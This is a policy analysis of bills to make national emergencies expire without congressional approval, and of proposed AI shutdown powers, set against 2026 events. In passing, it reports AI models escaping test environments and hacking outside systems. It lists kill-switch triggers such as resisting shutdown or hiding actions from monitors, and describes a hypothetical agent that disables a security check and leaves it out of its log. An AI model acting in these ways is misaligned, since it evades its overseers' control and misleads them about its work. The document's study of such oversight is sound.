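Congress can vote to end a national emergency without waiting for a court to strike down an emergency order. But an emergency continues by default, and if the president vetoes the resolution ending it, Congress has to override the veto. Several bills would reverse that default by making emergencies expire within weeks unless both chambers voted to keep them.

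### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

A joint resolution ending an emergency needs only a simple majority in each chamber, and senators cannot filibuster it. But a president will usually veto a resolution against his own emergency, and an override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, as Stevenson (2026) explains in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

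Congress has come nowhere near those numbers in its recent attempts.

| Emergency | Senate vote to end it | House vote to end it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, first attempt (2019) | 59–41 | 245–182 | Trump vetoed it, and the House override failed, 248–181 |
| Southern border, second attempt (2019) | 54–41 | 236–174 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate override failed, 53–36 |
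| Canada tariffs (2025 and 2026) | 51–48 | 219–211, on a separate resolution | Congress did not end the emergency |
| Brazil tariffs (2025) | 52–48 | No vote on ending it; members set aside a motion to force one, 200–198 | The Senate's resolution stalled in the House |

The first override attempt received 248 of the 429 votes cast in the House, 38 short of the 286 it needed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), twelve Republican senators voted against Trump on the border emergency, but only four did on the Canada tariffs in April 2025.

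Congress had done even less to resist emergencies that rely on IEEPA, the law on foreign-linked transactions. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service study by Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), found that Congress did not try to end one until 2023. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 such emergencies, and 39 were still in force.

House leaders can also prevent a vote. The National Emergencies Act forces one by giving the committee in charge a deadline in calendar days. In March 2025 the Republican majority adopted a rule that the rest of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions on the Canada, Mexico and China emergencies, so the deadline never arrived. Leaders extended the block until February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the House then refused to extend it again and voted on the Canada tariffs over the leaders'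 objections.

### How the reform would work

Under an approval rule, the president could still declare an emergency and use its powers immediately, but the emergency would end after a fixed period unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The president would presumably sign a resolution supporting his own emergency, so a veto would no longer matter. He would need a majority in both chambers to continue the emergency, whereas today he needs just over a third of one chamber to sustain his veto of a resolution ending it.

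The new default would also end an emergency when Congress does nothing, whereas today a committee chair can keep one in force by delaying a resolution to terminate it. A House majority that wanted to protect the president would therefore have no reason to stop counting the days toward a required vote, as the House did in 2025.

The idea has had support from both parties for years. In 2019 a Senate committee approved an early version, the ARTICLE ONE Act, 12 to 2, according to a letter published by POGO, a government watchdog group. A House committee approved another version in September 2024, but the full House never considered it. Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the current version on August 20, 2026, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an announcement from Cohen's office.

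Two other bills use the same basic design. One is the emergency section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2026), a long bill on presidential power from Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland and more than 30 other Democrats. The other is the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), which Cohen introduced without Roy.

| | ARTICLE ONE Act, H.R. 10132 | Protecting Our Democracy Act, H.R. 8831 | National Emergencies Reform Act, H.R. 3908 |
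|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Roy (R) and Cohen (D) | Raskin and other Democrats | Cohen (D) |
| Introduced | August 2026 | May 2026 | June 2025 |
| Time before expiry | 30 calendar days | 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House | Same as H.R. 8831 |
| Committee deadline in the fast-track vote | 10 calendar days in each chamber | 10 calendar days in the Senate, 7 legislative days in the House | Same as H.R. 8831 |
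| Renewal | Yearly, with a new vote | Yearly, with a new vote | Yearly, with a new vote, for up to five years |
| Declaring it again after Congress fails to approve it | Barred for the rest of the president's term if the circumstances are "the same" | Barred for the rest of the term if they are "substantially the same" | Same as H.R. 8831 |
| Reports to Congress | With the declaration, then every six months | With the declaration, then every 90 days | With the declaration, then every three months |
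| Emergencies based only on IEEPA | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Powers that need no declared emergency | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | In committee | In committee |

Representative Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, has a simpler bill, the *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. An approved emergency would last two years before Congress had to vote again, according to PolicySoup's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025*. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. Neither bill has left committee.

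#### Calendar days or working days

Counting only the days when Congress meets gives members time to consider an emergency, but it can make the deadline much later than it sounds. An emergency declared at the start of the August recess might last into October. A House majority friendly to the president might try to postpone the deadline further by redefining a legislative day, as the House redefined a calendar day in 2025.

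The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) sets a limit of 30 calendar days, which is harder to manipulate because it applies to the emergency itself and not just to the procedure for a vote. A necessary emergency could expire during a recess, but the bill lets congressional leaders call members back. If an attack or other emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days start when it first convenes afterward.

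#### Approving some powers and rejecting others

All three bills require Congress to approve the statutes the president wants to use as well as the emergency itself. The ARTICLE ONE Act lets members amend the list of statutes during the fast-track vote. After a cyberattack, for example, Congress could grant the president the power to call up military reservists but refuse another. The other two bills do not allow amendments in the Senate, so the sponsor of a resolution would have to decide in advance what it covered.

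Raskin's and Cohen's bills would also let a president use emergency powers only to address the declared emergency, and not to fund something Congress has refused to fund. That would have barred Trump from using the border emergency to pay for his wall. Both bills would require presidents to give congressional committees their presidential emergency action documents, which are orders drafted in advance for a crisis. The Justice Department has referred to about 56 of them. If any concern AI or data centers, lawmakers would learn about them before a president signed one.

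### The exemption for IEEPA

For AI, the most important feature of a bill is whether it covers IEEPA, because IEEPA is the main power over technology companies that depends on a declared national emergency. Exempting IEEPA also removes most emergencies from the reform. When Aftergood (2019) described the first ARTICLE ONE Act in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, 34 emergencies were in force, and the act's IEEPA exemption covered all but three.

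A serious reason for the exemption is that presidents mostly use IEEPA for sanctions, which work partly because the targeted government expects them to last. If sanctions expired whenever Congress missed a vote, that government could wait until Congress was too busy to hold one and recover its frozen money. Congress also generally supports sanctions, and Casey and colleagues note that it has repeatedly directed presidents to impose them under IEEPA.

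But IEEPA also reaches American companies that do business with foreigners, and the tariff emergencies showed how far a president may try to stretch it. A full exemption would let an order telling American companies whom they may serve continue without congressional approval, just like a freeze on a dictator's bank account. Congress could limit the exemption to sanctions on named foreign governments, organizations and people, so that such an order would need approval. The Brennan Center has proposed a separate reform of IEEPA, which it developed after consulting former sanctions officials.

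The *REPUBLIC Act* shows how the exemption tends to enter these bills. The version introduced in 2024 (U.S. Congress) did not exclude IEEPA emergencies and separately limited the powers in IEEPA itself. A committee substitute (U.S. Senate) added the exclusion. Representative Brendan Boyle's Congressional Power of the Purse Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) also has one.

### Two tests

#### An emergency over foreign use of American computing power

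Suppose that in May 2027 the president declares an emergency over foreign companies that rent American data centers to train AI models for hacking. Relying only on IEEPA, he orders cloud providers to stop serving customers in 30 countries.

If the Protecting Our Democracy Act were law, the order against the hackers would take effect immediately. The president would have to send Congress a report explaining the threat, how long he expected the emergency to last and what he planned to do. If either chamber failed to approve the emergency in time, the cloud providers could take their foreign customers back.

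Congress could not use the fast-track resolution to keep the ban for North Korea and lift it for Norway. The resolution may only approve declarations, orders and a list of statutes, so any more specific change would need an ordinary bill. Members could still refuse to approve the emergency until the president narrowed his order, giving them influence they lack today.

A president could postpone the vote by issuing the same order under an existing emergency. The 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity relies on IEEPA, and the bill would require Congress to approve that emergency only at its yearly renewal in April. An order issued in May could last almost 11 months before a vote. Congress could prevent this by requiring a separate vote on any new order that restricts what American companies may sell.

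The ARTICLE ONE Act would not require Congress to vote on this emergency, because the Act exempts emergencies that rely only on IEEPA. If the president also used the emergency to call up reservists to guard data centers, the whole emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A president who wanted to avoid a vote could do so by not calling up reservists.

The bill would still affect some AI policy. Trump's energy emergency does not depend on IEEPA, so it would end at its next anniversary unless Congress approved it. If it ended, Trump could no longer use the emergency to waive conditions on subsidies under the Defense Production Act. The orders keeping coal plants open do not depend on the emergency and would continue.

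#### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Neither bill would have affected the June 2026 letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not need a declared emergency to send it, so the bills' rules on congressional approval, reporting and expiration would not have applied.

If a ban on foreign customers under IEEPA needed a vote in Congress and a letter from the commerce secretary under export control law did not, officials would prefer the letter whenever it could plausibly achieve the same result. A strict rule for declared emergencies could therefore push more AI orders into export control law, where companies have fewer ways to challenge them.

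### Putting an expiry rule in each statute

Congress could avoid that problem by writing an expiry rule into each power. The original REPUBLIC Act similarly put separate limits on the Communications Act, IEEPA and the Insurrection Act. Boyle's bill would amend the president's wartime powers over communications.

The main difficulty is the number of orders. The Commerce Department regularly sends "is informed" letters about chips, and the Pentagon routinely issues priority orders for equipment. Congress could not debate every order, so it would have to limit itself to the most important ones.

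The rule could cover any export-control letter that restricts access to an AI model for users in most of the world. Such a letter might expire after 60 days unless Congress approved it. Lutnick lifted his controls well before 60 days had passed, but the limit would prevent a temporary order from becoming a permanent licensing system.

Congress could let priority orders that put the Pentagon first in line for an existing service continue as now, but make those that override a developer's usage restrictions or demand a retrained model expire after 30 days. It could also make the power to issue priority orders depend on a declared national emergency, as H.R. 7688 is meant to do, and then apply the general approval rule.

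**Supply-chain designations.** Under a 90-day limit, the Pentagon's March designation of Anthropic would have expired around the beginning of June, when the department reaffirmed it on its own authority. But a vote by Congress to exclude a named company could violate the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. The Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky made that argument against a law banning its products from federal systems and lost in 2018. An American company that had merely criticized the government would have a better case. For these designations, an independent reviewer would be safer than a vote in Congress.

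**Electricity and communications.** If orders under section 202(c) had needed congressional approval after 90 days, the first order to keep the Campbell coal plant open would have forced a vote in August 2025. Energy regulators can judge most shortages better than Congress can, so Congress might vote only on orders that last longer than a season. Closing communications networks is a much larger step and should be rare enough for Congress to vote on every case.

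### Objections

Requiring congressional approval could cause paralysis, because Congress sometimes fails to renew powers that most members want. It has let both the Defense Production Act and the old export control statute lapse more than once. Presidents used IEEPA to keep the export rules in force, but if the approval requirement had covered IEEPA, Congress would have had to approve that use too.

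But these lapses happened under ordinary procedures, and the bills would make a vote much easier to get. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a committee that did nothing would lose control of the resolution after 10 days. The Senate could debate it for up to 10 hours and the House for two. Congress can also move quickly in an obvious crisis. Three days after the September 11 attacks, it authorized force against those responsible, with a single vote against.

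**Partisan blockage.** An opposition party might reject a justified emergency because it distrusts the president or wants to deny him a success. Most members sided with their party in the votes in the table above, which suggests that the danger is real. In the computing example, a chamber controlled by the opposition could end a ban that protects hospitals from hackers.

The president could still act alone for several weeks while showing members of Congress the evidence. He could also ask for narrower powers. But if Congress refused, all three bills would stop him from declaring the emergency again for the rest of his term, even if better evidence appeared. Congress could allow a second declaration when the facts have materially changed, though presidents would probably claim that often. Without the approval requirement, a president could keep a disputed emergency in place for years with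 the support of a third of one chamber, which seems worse.

Congress might approve every emergency without much thought, because it has skipped its six-month reviews and tends to extend the Defense Production Act unchanged. Raskin's bill makes this easier by letting one resolution approve several emergencies. With nearly 50 in force, members would probably vote on most of them in batches.

This is mainly a problem for old emergencies that nobody opposes. A contested order would attract attention, and the president would need a majority for it. Routine approval could still weaken a company's later lawsuit, because judges are more willing to uphold a president's action when Congress has supported it. The bills address this by stating that approving an emergency gives the president no additional legal authority. A developer could therefore argue that IEEPA does not allow a particular order,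 even after Congress approved the emergency behind it.

### What changes in January 2027

All of these bills will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Roy gave up his House seat to run for Texas attorney general, so the ARTICLE ONE Act will need another Republican to lead it.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. They had won 260 House seats by December 4, with two races undecided, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). They will also have 56 Senate seats, including two independents who vote with them.

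Those majorities are large enough for Democrats to pass a resolution ending an existing emergency without Republican votes. Republican leaders will no longer be able to keep such resolutions off the House floor. But Trump can veto each one, and Democrats would need the votes of about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

Passing a reform of the National Emergencies Act would be harder. Opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill, so the reform would need the support of at least four Republican senators to reach a final vote, and then Trump's signature or a veto override. Philip Wallach, a scholar at the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, told Stevenson that override coalitions no longer looked inconceivable for bills returning power to Congress. Trump would have a strong reason to veto this one. If it took effect immediately and covered IEEPA, Democrats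 could end any emergency he declared by not voting on it.

Congress could make the reform easier to accept by delaying its start until January 20, 2029, when the next president takes office. Neither party knows who that will be, so both would have a reason to want a fair rule. The delay would leave Trump's powers unchanged for the rest of his term. Congress could also add the reform to a bill the president needs, such as a defense authorization or a longer extension of the Defense Production Act.

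Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement, including for the evidence behind Lutnick's letter and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Subpoenas could not cancel either kind of order, but officials would have to expect questions about the next order while it was still in force.

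## Shutdown powers written for AI

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, because no statute dealt directly with dangerous AI systems. Congress could pass a statute that did, with procedures that his order lacked. But that statute would have to give the government an explicit power to shut down AI systems, which a president could misuse against a developer he disliked.

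A statute that clearly authorized shutdown orders would also weaken a developer's best legal defense. In June, Anthropic could have argued that using a model over the internet is not an export. Under such a statute, the company could dispute only whether the facts justified the order. Any new power would therefore need limits strong enough to replace the protection that companies now get from gaps in older laws.

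### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

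The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others as a service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model because it would have earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when Lutnick ordered its withdrawal. A court would probably count a company's revenue from all its large models, but Congress could easily make that explicit.

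The secretary of homeland security would run the system through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would have 90 days to require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

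Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that 86 percent of voters in a poll supported requiring developers to have a guaranteed way to shut a model down. The bill would also let the government order developers to use it.

#### What would justify an order

The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

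- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people died or the economic damage reached $100 million.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

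None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing". The bill's text does not fit the Hugging Face breach or the security concerns about Anthropic's models well, though Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both.

OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach happened during structured testing. The government would have a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and this uncertainty could affect many cases. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems from evaluation environments, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Congress could state that the testing exclusion ends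 once a model reaches a system outside the test.

In Anthropic's case, officials worried about what people might do with the models. Nobody reported deaths or major damage, and neither model had resisted a shutdown. The secretary probably could not have ordered their withdrawal under this bill.

The same gap would appear if testers found that a model already on sale could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the text requires an incident to have already occurred. The secretary would have to wait for deaths or damage unless the model had also shown one of the other listed behaviors.

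In other cases the bill would allow an order too easily, because an AI hiding an action or pursuing an unintended goal is grounds for one even if nobody is harmed. An AI agent that turns off a security check to finish a programming task and leaves this out of its activity log has arguably done both. Minor incidents like this could give a secretary a pretext to act against a developer the president disliked.

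The bill's main protection against such pretexts is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Closing an entire service over one disabled security check would clearly fail that test. A smaller order, such as suspending an account the secretary considers risky, might pass. That option would be useful against a hacker, but an official might also try to use it against a newspaper or a political campaign.

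#### Evidence, duration and appeal

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The president appoints all three. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require the secretary to show the company any evidence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help later investigators. The department would also have to audit the company, but only to check that it had obeyed the order.

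The bill sets no limit on how long an order can last and no procedure for lifting one. When writing the general rules for companies, the secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The bill does not repeat these duties for emergency orders, so the secretary could cut off a hospital's software without first considering the effect on patients.

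A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The same court took more than six months to decide Anthropic's challenge to its supply-chain designation. The bill gives customers no right to appeal.

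Few companies would disobey an order while they waited. After notice and a hearing, the secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its models would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

An order under the bill would still be more transparent than an is-informed letter. The company would have to tell its users about the order as far as practicable. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order and the actions required, although the bill sets no deadline.

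### Blocking a model before release

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed letting the government block a model's deployment after an outside assessment, with protections against favoritism. This could prevent the biological weapon in the earlier example, because officials could act before anyone used the model. The assessment would also give a judge evidence to examine.

Amodei's company has been the target of two disputed government orders, so he has an interest in protections against favoritism. Those protections would be just as useful to his competitors under a president who preferred Anthropic. But established developers can afford assessments more easily than new ones, and a power to stop any model before release is close to a licensing system. That power would affect all covered developers, including those whose models had never caused trouble.

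Whoever chose the assessor could bias the result. An assessor hired by the developer might be lenient to keep its customer, and an official might choose one likely to give the answer the official wanted. Congress could reduce both problems by assigning assessors at random from an approved list and requiring them to test competing models in the same way.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

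Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, Congress itself would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

A ban written into law applies to every developer, so an official could not begin by choosing one company to shut down. Much would still depend on how the law defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The best models on sale in December 2026 already match people at many kinds of mental work, so a regulator could plausibly apply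 the ban to existing products. The other part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency advised by a board of experts. It would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

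The pause would end once the agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The president would therefore have a lot of influence over how long it lasted. A president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving the agency without a leader, while one who supported it could shorten the pause by rushing out weak rules. After the pause, officials would review models, so the risk of favoritism would return. Congress could set a deadline for the rules and let developers sue if the agency missed it.

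### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the accord covers more than the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

The two-page accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior, including whether it hacks into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them independently, and a board committee oversees the process. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies already followed several of these practices,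 but that OpenAI's controls had not contained the model that broke into Hugging Face.

The accord originally had no deadlines. After meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are due to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and are aiming for a first compliance review by a board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

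Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. A company could openly leave the accord without breaking any law, though it might be sued for deception if it falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

But the companies have a strong reason to keep their promises, because the government can still use its older powers against them, including the export controls that Lutnick reserved the right to restore. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines.

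The accord's four layers place no corresponding limit on the president. He could order a model's withdrawal the day after its developer passed an audit. The administration's voluntary process for reviewing new models, which Trump set up by executive order in June, has also drawn complaints about secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocates in a September letter urging Trump to publish the framework. Developers' competitors and customers can't easily tell whether officials apply the procedure equally if they aren't able to read it.

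### One checklist for all of them

The table compares the two bills and the accord on eight points that determine how easily a president could misuse a shutdown power. The entries for the superintelligence ban are based on its sponsors' summary.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident that has already occurred | A model's abilities; during the pause, any advanced AI development | No government trigger |
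| Decision-maker | The homeland security secretary | Congress sets the ban; a cabinet-level agency enforces it | The developer |
| Evidence | No standard | Government monitoring, with expert advice | Internal monitoring and an outside audit |
| Duration | No limit | Permanent ban; pause lasts until rules are ready | The developer decides |
| Notice | To users, after the order | Not in the summary | No duty to tell users |
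| Review | The secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Not in the summary | A committee of the company's board |
| Report to Congress | Required, with no deadline | Not in the summary | None |
| Equal treatment | No rule on comparable models | The same ban for every developer | The same commitments for all six signatories |

The AI Kill Switch Act is strongest on the trigger, because a judge can check a shutdown order against a written list of incidents. It is weakest on evidence and duration. Amodei's proposal would help most with evidence and equal treatment.

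#### The most constrained version

Congress could combine the best parts by letting the secretary act in two situations. The first is an incident on Lieu and Moran's list, although hiding an action or pursuing an unintended goal would count only if it had caused serious harm or was about to. The second is an outside assessment showing that a model gives attackers a dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere.

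The order would take effect immediately. The secretary would have to consider hospitals and other essential users, then choose the mildest measure that would deal with the danger. The company would receive the evidence with the order and would have to tell its customers. Congress would receive a full report within three days, in a classified setting if necessary.

The order would expire after 15 days, like orders under section 215A of the Federal Power Act. During that time, independent assessors would run the same tests on the model and its closest competitors. The assessors could use the records of the auditors that companies are hiring under the accord, but should not work for those auditors, because the companies pay them. To extend the order, the secretary would have to bring a case in federal court and persuade the court with the test results. Customers could tell the court how the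 shutdown was harming them.

Under this version, Lutnick's order of June 12 would have expired on June 27. To keep Fable 5 offline for the three extra days, he would have had to show a judge that the jailbreak gave attackers something new. The larger difference is that he would have needed an outside assessment before acting, and Anthropic would have seen the evidence on the first day.

#### What the limits would cost

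Requiring an assessment could delay the first order, because assessors might need days to test a model that an intelligence agency already had good reason to fear. Congress could let the secretary act for 72 hours while assessors finished an initial test, though a president could use that exception to disrupt a competitor's product launch.

Under the 15-day limit, a judge might let a harmful model return because testers sometimes fail to reproduce a real danger. Handing over the evidence could also reveal an intelligence source or show employees how a jailbreak works. Congress could let company lawyers with security clearances see the sensitive parts, but the engineers who had to fix the model might need them too.

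Fair comparisons would require a permanent group of testers with enough computing power and access to every leading model. If Congress didn't pay for this, the secretary would either miss the deadlines or rely on the developers' own tests. No version of the power could recall a model whose weights are already public.

Foreign customers might dislike any formal shutdown power. According to Politico, Reuters reported in July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a US "kill switch". The June order had already shown these customers that they could lose access overnight. A law that set a time limit and required published reasons might worry them less than the current uncertainty, but some would still prefer a supplier outside US government control.

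### The objection that the power will grow

Presidents often use emergency powers for purposes Congress did not expect, as with Trump's tariffs and the orders to keep coal plants open. A power to shut down models that escape human control could similarly be extended to models that produce answers a president considers dangerous.

Lieu and Moran's bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so a secretary could extend the law to much smaller developers without a vote in Congress. This flexibility is practical because a dollar threshold may miss powerful models as the cost of computing falls. Congress could keep the annual review but require its own approval before the law reached more companies.

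Opposition to these powers does not follow party lines. On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Another Republican, Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul also sponsored the 2020 bill to remove the president's power to close communications networks.

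Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that the government already uses this power without one. Lieu's office said the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop Anthropic's models in June. Even if Congress rejects every shutdown bill, the next president could send a similar letter.

The reply is persuasive about the danger of doing nothing, but it does not show that the AI Kill Switch Act would make abuse less likely. The bill leaves export controls, supply-chain designations and the Defense Production Act unchanged. A president would gain one more power and could still choose whichever had the fewest limits. Even with the bill in force, Lutnick could have sent his letter to Anthropic.

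Congress could close that route by making the new procedure the only lawful way to withdraw an AI model from general use. It did something similar in 1978, when it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means for certain kinds of surveillance. President George W. Bush still authorized wiretaps without the required court orders after the September 11 attacks, so such a clause does not guarantee that a president will obey it. It would still give a developer a much better case in court, because under Justice Jackson's framework a president has the least power when defying a statute.

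An exclusivity clause would have to exempt ordinary export licensing, since the government has good reasons to stop a company from sending model weights to a foreign military. The clause could apply to any order that predictably cuts off most of a model's users. It would have covered Lutnick's letter if officials knew that Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans.

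## Whether Congress can bind the president, and who enforces the limit

A president could object that the Constitution does not let Congress limit his power over AI. He might argue that he alone commands the armed forces, that he decides matters of national security, or that he must control everyone in the executive branch. Court decisions give each argument some support, but none would defeat most of the reforms now before Congress. Making a president obey a valid limit is often harder than establishing that Congress can impose it.

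### Command of the armed forces

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Article I lets Congress declare war, raise and pay for armies, and make rules for the armed forces. The Supreme Court sided with Congress in an early conflict between these powers, *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from those ports as well. Captain George Little seized one, and the Court made him pay damages because the order could not authorize a seizure that the statute did not allow.

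In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court stopped President George W. Bush from trying a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay before a military commission that did not follow Congress's rules for military justice. The majority noted that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has validly placed on his war powers.

The best precedent for a president resisting limits set by Congress is a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing for four justices, thought Congress could not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." A law requiring tests before the Pentagon buys an AI weapon does not direct a campaign, but one forbidding a general to use that weapon against an advancing tank column comes much closer to doing so.

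Presidents usually raise this objection outside court. They sign a bill but add a signing statement saying they will apply certain provisions only as far as they think the Constitution allows.

### National security and *Zivotofsky*

Presidents who claim exclusive power over national security often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. But Congress had authorized the arms embargo at issue, so the president was not defying a statute.

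*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) is more useful to them because the president defied a statute and won. A 2002 law let citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to list it, because presidents had avoided recognizing any country's sovereignty over the city. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the president alone has the power to recognize countries and their territory, partly because the Constitution gives him the duty to receive ambassadors. Congress therefore could not make him contradict his own position in an official document.

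The Court rejected the government's broader claim to exclusive power over diplomatic relations. Kennedy pointed out that Congress could still refuse to fund an embassy or confirm an ambassador. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs.

A president could cite *Zivotofsky* against a law dictating what he must tell China about AI, but the case would help him much less against a law limiting when he may shut down an American company's model. The table ranks the main kinds of limit from safest to most doubtful.

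| Kind of limit | Example | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a power Congress granted | A shutdown order expires after 15 days | Low, because Congress could repeal the whole power |
| Limits on spending and contracts | No money for AI that rates Americans' politics | Low, unless the limit controls a decision that belongs to the president alone |
| Rules for surveillance inside the country | A court order before AI tracks a person | Fairly low, because Congress has regulated wiretapping for decades |
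| Design and testing rules for weapons | Independent tests before troops receive a weapon | Moderate, and higher if the rule has no exception for urgent needs |
| Rules for a battle in progress | No use of an available AI system against a particular target | High |

A law requiring that a nuclear launch order be carried out by people falls between the last two rows. It leaves the decision to the president but controls how the armed forces carry it out.

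### Officials the president cannot dismiss

A recent Supreme Court ruling makes it very difficult for Congress to give a shutdown power to an official who is independent of the president. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf.

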